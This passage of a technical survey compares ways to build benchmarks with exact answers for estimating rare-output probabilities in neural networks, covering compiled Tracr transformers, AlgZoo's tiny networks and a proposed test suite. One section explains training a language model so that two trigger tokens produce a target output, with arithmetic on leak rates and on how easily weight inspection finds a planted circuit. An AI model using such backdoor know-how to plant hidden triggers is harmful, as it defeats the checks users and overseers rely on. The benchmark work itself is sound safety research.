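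The organisers can also build both versions of the three-token trigger, with and without a response to incomplete phrases. Let a, b and c be 1 if the first, second and third token of the three-token phrase are in place at a fixed position, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the highest logit among the other tokens is always 9. Two possible formulas for the target's logit are

z_t = 4 · (a + b + c) and z_t = 10 · ReLU(a + b + c − 2).

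With all three tokens present, the two networks' logits are 12 and 10, so both output the target. With only two tokens, the logits are 8 and 0, and neither network outputs it. An estimator should therefore return 10⁻⁹ for both networks.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses two Tracr networks that compute the same function in different ways. Both detect an "a" followed by a "b", but one uses a joint rule for the pair, while the other checks separately whether the previous token is "a" and the current one is "b". Their outputs agreed at every position in all 30 sequences of one to four letters.

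Unlike most trained transformers, compiled networks are sparse and have no normalisation layers. One of the dimensions in the "x" example is always 1, so its variance is zero and whitening is impossible without a small correction, which the published QLD algorithm includes. Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. This makes the networks more realistic, but their outputs may differ from the program's, so the organisers can no longer read the probability off the program.

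Later projects extend the idea. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), language models write programs that build a network's weights from a plain-language specification, and the result is then certified. Its survey of related work includes Tracr-Bench, in which a language model writes the RASP programs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one collection of 121 programs and another of 86, whose networks received extra training to make them more like ordinary transformers. Such networks need the same check as compressed ones.

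An output's probability could now be known exactly even in a language model with billions of parameters, if the output depended only on a calculation compiled into the model's weights. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) embeds the calculations of a small trained network in a larger language model and reproduces them exactly in the larger model's number format. It builds on a compiler that put a working processor into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters.

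### Triggers planted by training

Another way to get a rare event is to train a language model to output the target whenever two particular tokens appear at two fixed positions. If each token has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and they are independent, both appear with probability 10⁻⁸. Neyman and colleagues use similar arithmetic to show the value of understanding a network's structure. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately would take a few million.

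The product is correct only if the two tokens have fixed positions and occur independently. If they may appear anywhere in a 20-token input, there are 380 ways to place them, and the probability rises to 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. In ordinary text the tokens may depend on each other. If the second token follows the first half of the time, the pair has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Even a correct calculation gives only the probability of the trigger. A trained network may also produce the target output on other inputs, and those inputs can easily have a higher total probability than the trigger. For example, if the network also produces the target when an equally common synonym replaces the trigger's first token, the true probability of the output is twice the planned one.

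Write r for the share of inputs with both tokens that produce the target, ℓ₁ for the share of inputs with exactly one of them, and ℓ₀ for the share of inputs with neither. The true probability is approximately

10⁻⁸ · r + 2 × 10⁻⁴ · ℓ₁ + ℓ₀.

Testers can measure r with a few hundred inputs that contain both tokens. The leak rates are harder to measure, because testers have to show that these rates are almost zero. If a test with N inputs finds no leak, the leak rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. The next table shows how many inputs testers would need to rule out an error of 10% from each source.

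| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Leak rate that adds 10% | Inputs to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one trigger token | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 600,000 |
| Neither trigger token | nearly 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

The second check takes nearly as many runs as Wu and Hilton's reference sample, so planting a trigger by training saves few of the runs needed for an accurate reference. One large sample can check many triggers in the same network if each has its own target token. But checking a trigger with a probability of 10⁻¹² would take 30 trillion runs. Without that check, the organisers would only know that the true probability is at least 10⁻¹² · r.

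A benchmark could rule out leaks by adding a new token and a small compiled circuit to a trained model. The token's logit would stay far below all others unless the circuit raised it, which would happen only when both trigger tokens were present. The token's probability would then be known exactly, however rare the trigger. But because the circuit would be separate from the rest of the network, a method that inspects the weights might find it far more easily than anything a model had learned.

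### AlgZoo's tiny trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC has focused mostly on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one standard normal number at a time instead of tokens, and the rare event is a wrong answer.

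The smallest network discussed in the post has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. It ought to switch its answer exactly where x₀ = x₁. Its actual boundary is at a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ come from the weights and differ by about one part in 2¹¹. The network is wrong only between these two lines. Because all directions are equally likely, the error probability is the share of them that lies between the lines, which is

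1/(2π · 2¹¹), or about 1 in 13,000.

This closely matches the measured error rate. The analysis also led ARC to a set of weights that makes no errors, which would be a useful test for methods that can't return zero.

The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger networks. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, and Wu computes the exact accuracy by treating every region separately. A network with three inputs and four hidden neurons has at most 2¹² = 4,096 regions, and Girard's theorem gives the necessary areas. A network with ten inputs and 16 hidden neurons could have up to 2¹⁶⁰ regions, and no general formula exists for their sizes.

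That larger network has 432 parameters and is 95.3% accurate. ARC partly understands how it works but has no mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that is as good as sampling, and has posed finding one as an open challenge. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, the post suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks.

Errors as common as 4.7% are easy to measure by sampling, so this network doesn't test rare-event estimation. It is useful for a benchmark because it shows how hard trained weights are to analyse, even when there are only a few hundred.

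### Comparing the candidates

| Problem | Exact answer | Token inputs | Trained weights | Score | Realistic size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with every input tested | yes | yes, with about 10¹⁰ sequences at most | yes | depends on training | the network can be, the input space can't |
| Half-spaces | special cases and three dimensions | no | no | graded | no |
| Random 3-SAT | yes, with a few dozen variables | two values per position | no | graded, with ties | no |
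| Automaton | yes | yes | no network | graded or flat, by choice | vocabulary and length can be |
| Compiled transformer | yes, if the program's answer is computable | yes | no | graded or flat, by choice | usually tiny, though billions of parameters are possible |
| Trigger planted by training | only after a check for leaks | yes | yes | depends on training | yes |
| AlgZoo, second-largest number | smallest networks only | no | yes | graded | no |

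ARC has compared its mechanistic estimators with plain sampling on half-spaces, 3-SAT and permanents, but it judged them by average squared error, not by their accuracy on rare events. Its work on random networks with Gaussian inputs did include a rare-event test. Researchers have compared rare-event estimators on Wu and Hilton's transformers, but they used sampled reference values instead of exact ones. Tracr's developers intended it for testing interpretability methods, and AlgZoo's challenge concerns accuracy.

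Several of these problems could be combined into a new test suite. Its core would be Wu and Hilton's transformers, restricted to a set of inputs small enough for the organisers to test every one. This would show how well methods handle trained weights. The suite would also include groups of three compiled networks with the same vocabulary and input distribution. The first would respond gradually to the three-token phrase, the second only to the complete phrase, and the third never. The correct answers would be 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁹ and 0. The second and third networks would expose methods that rely only on ordinary samples, because those methods can't tell the two apart.
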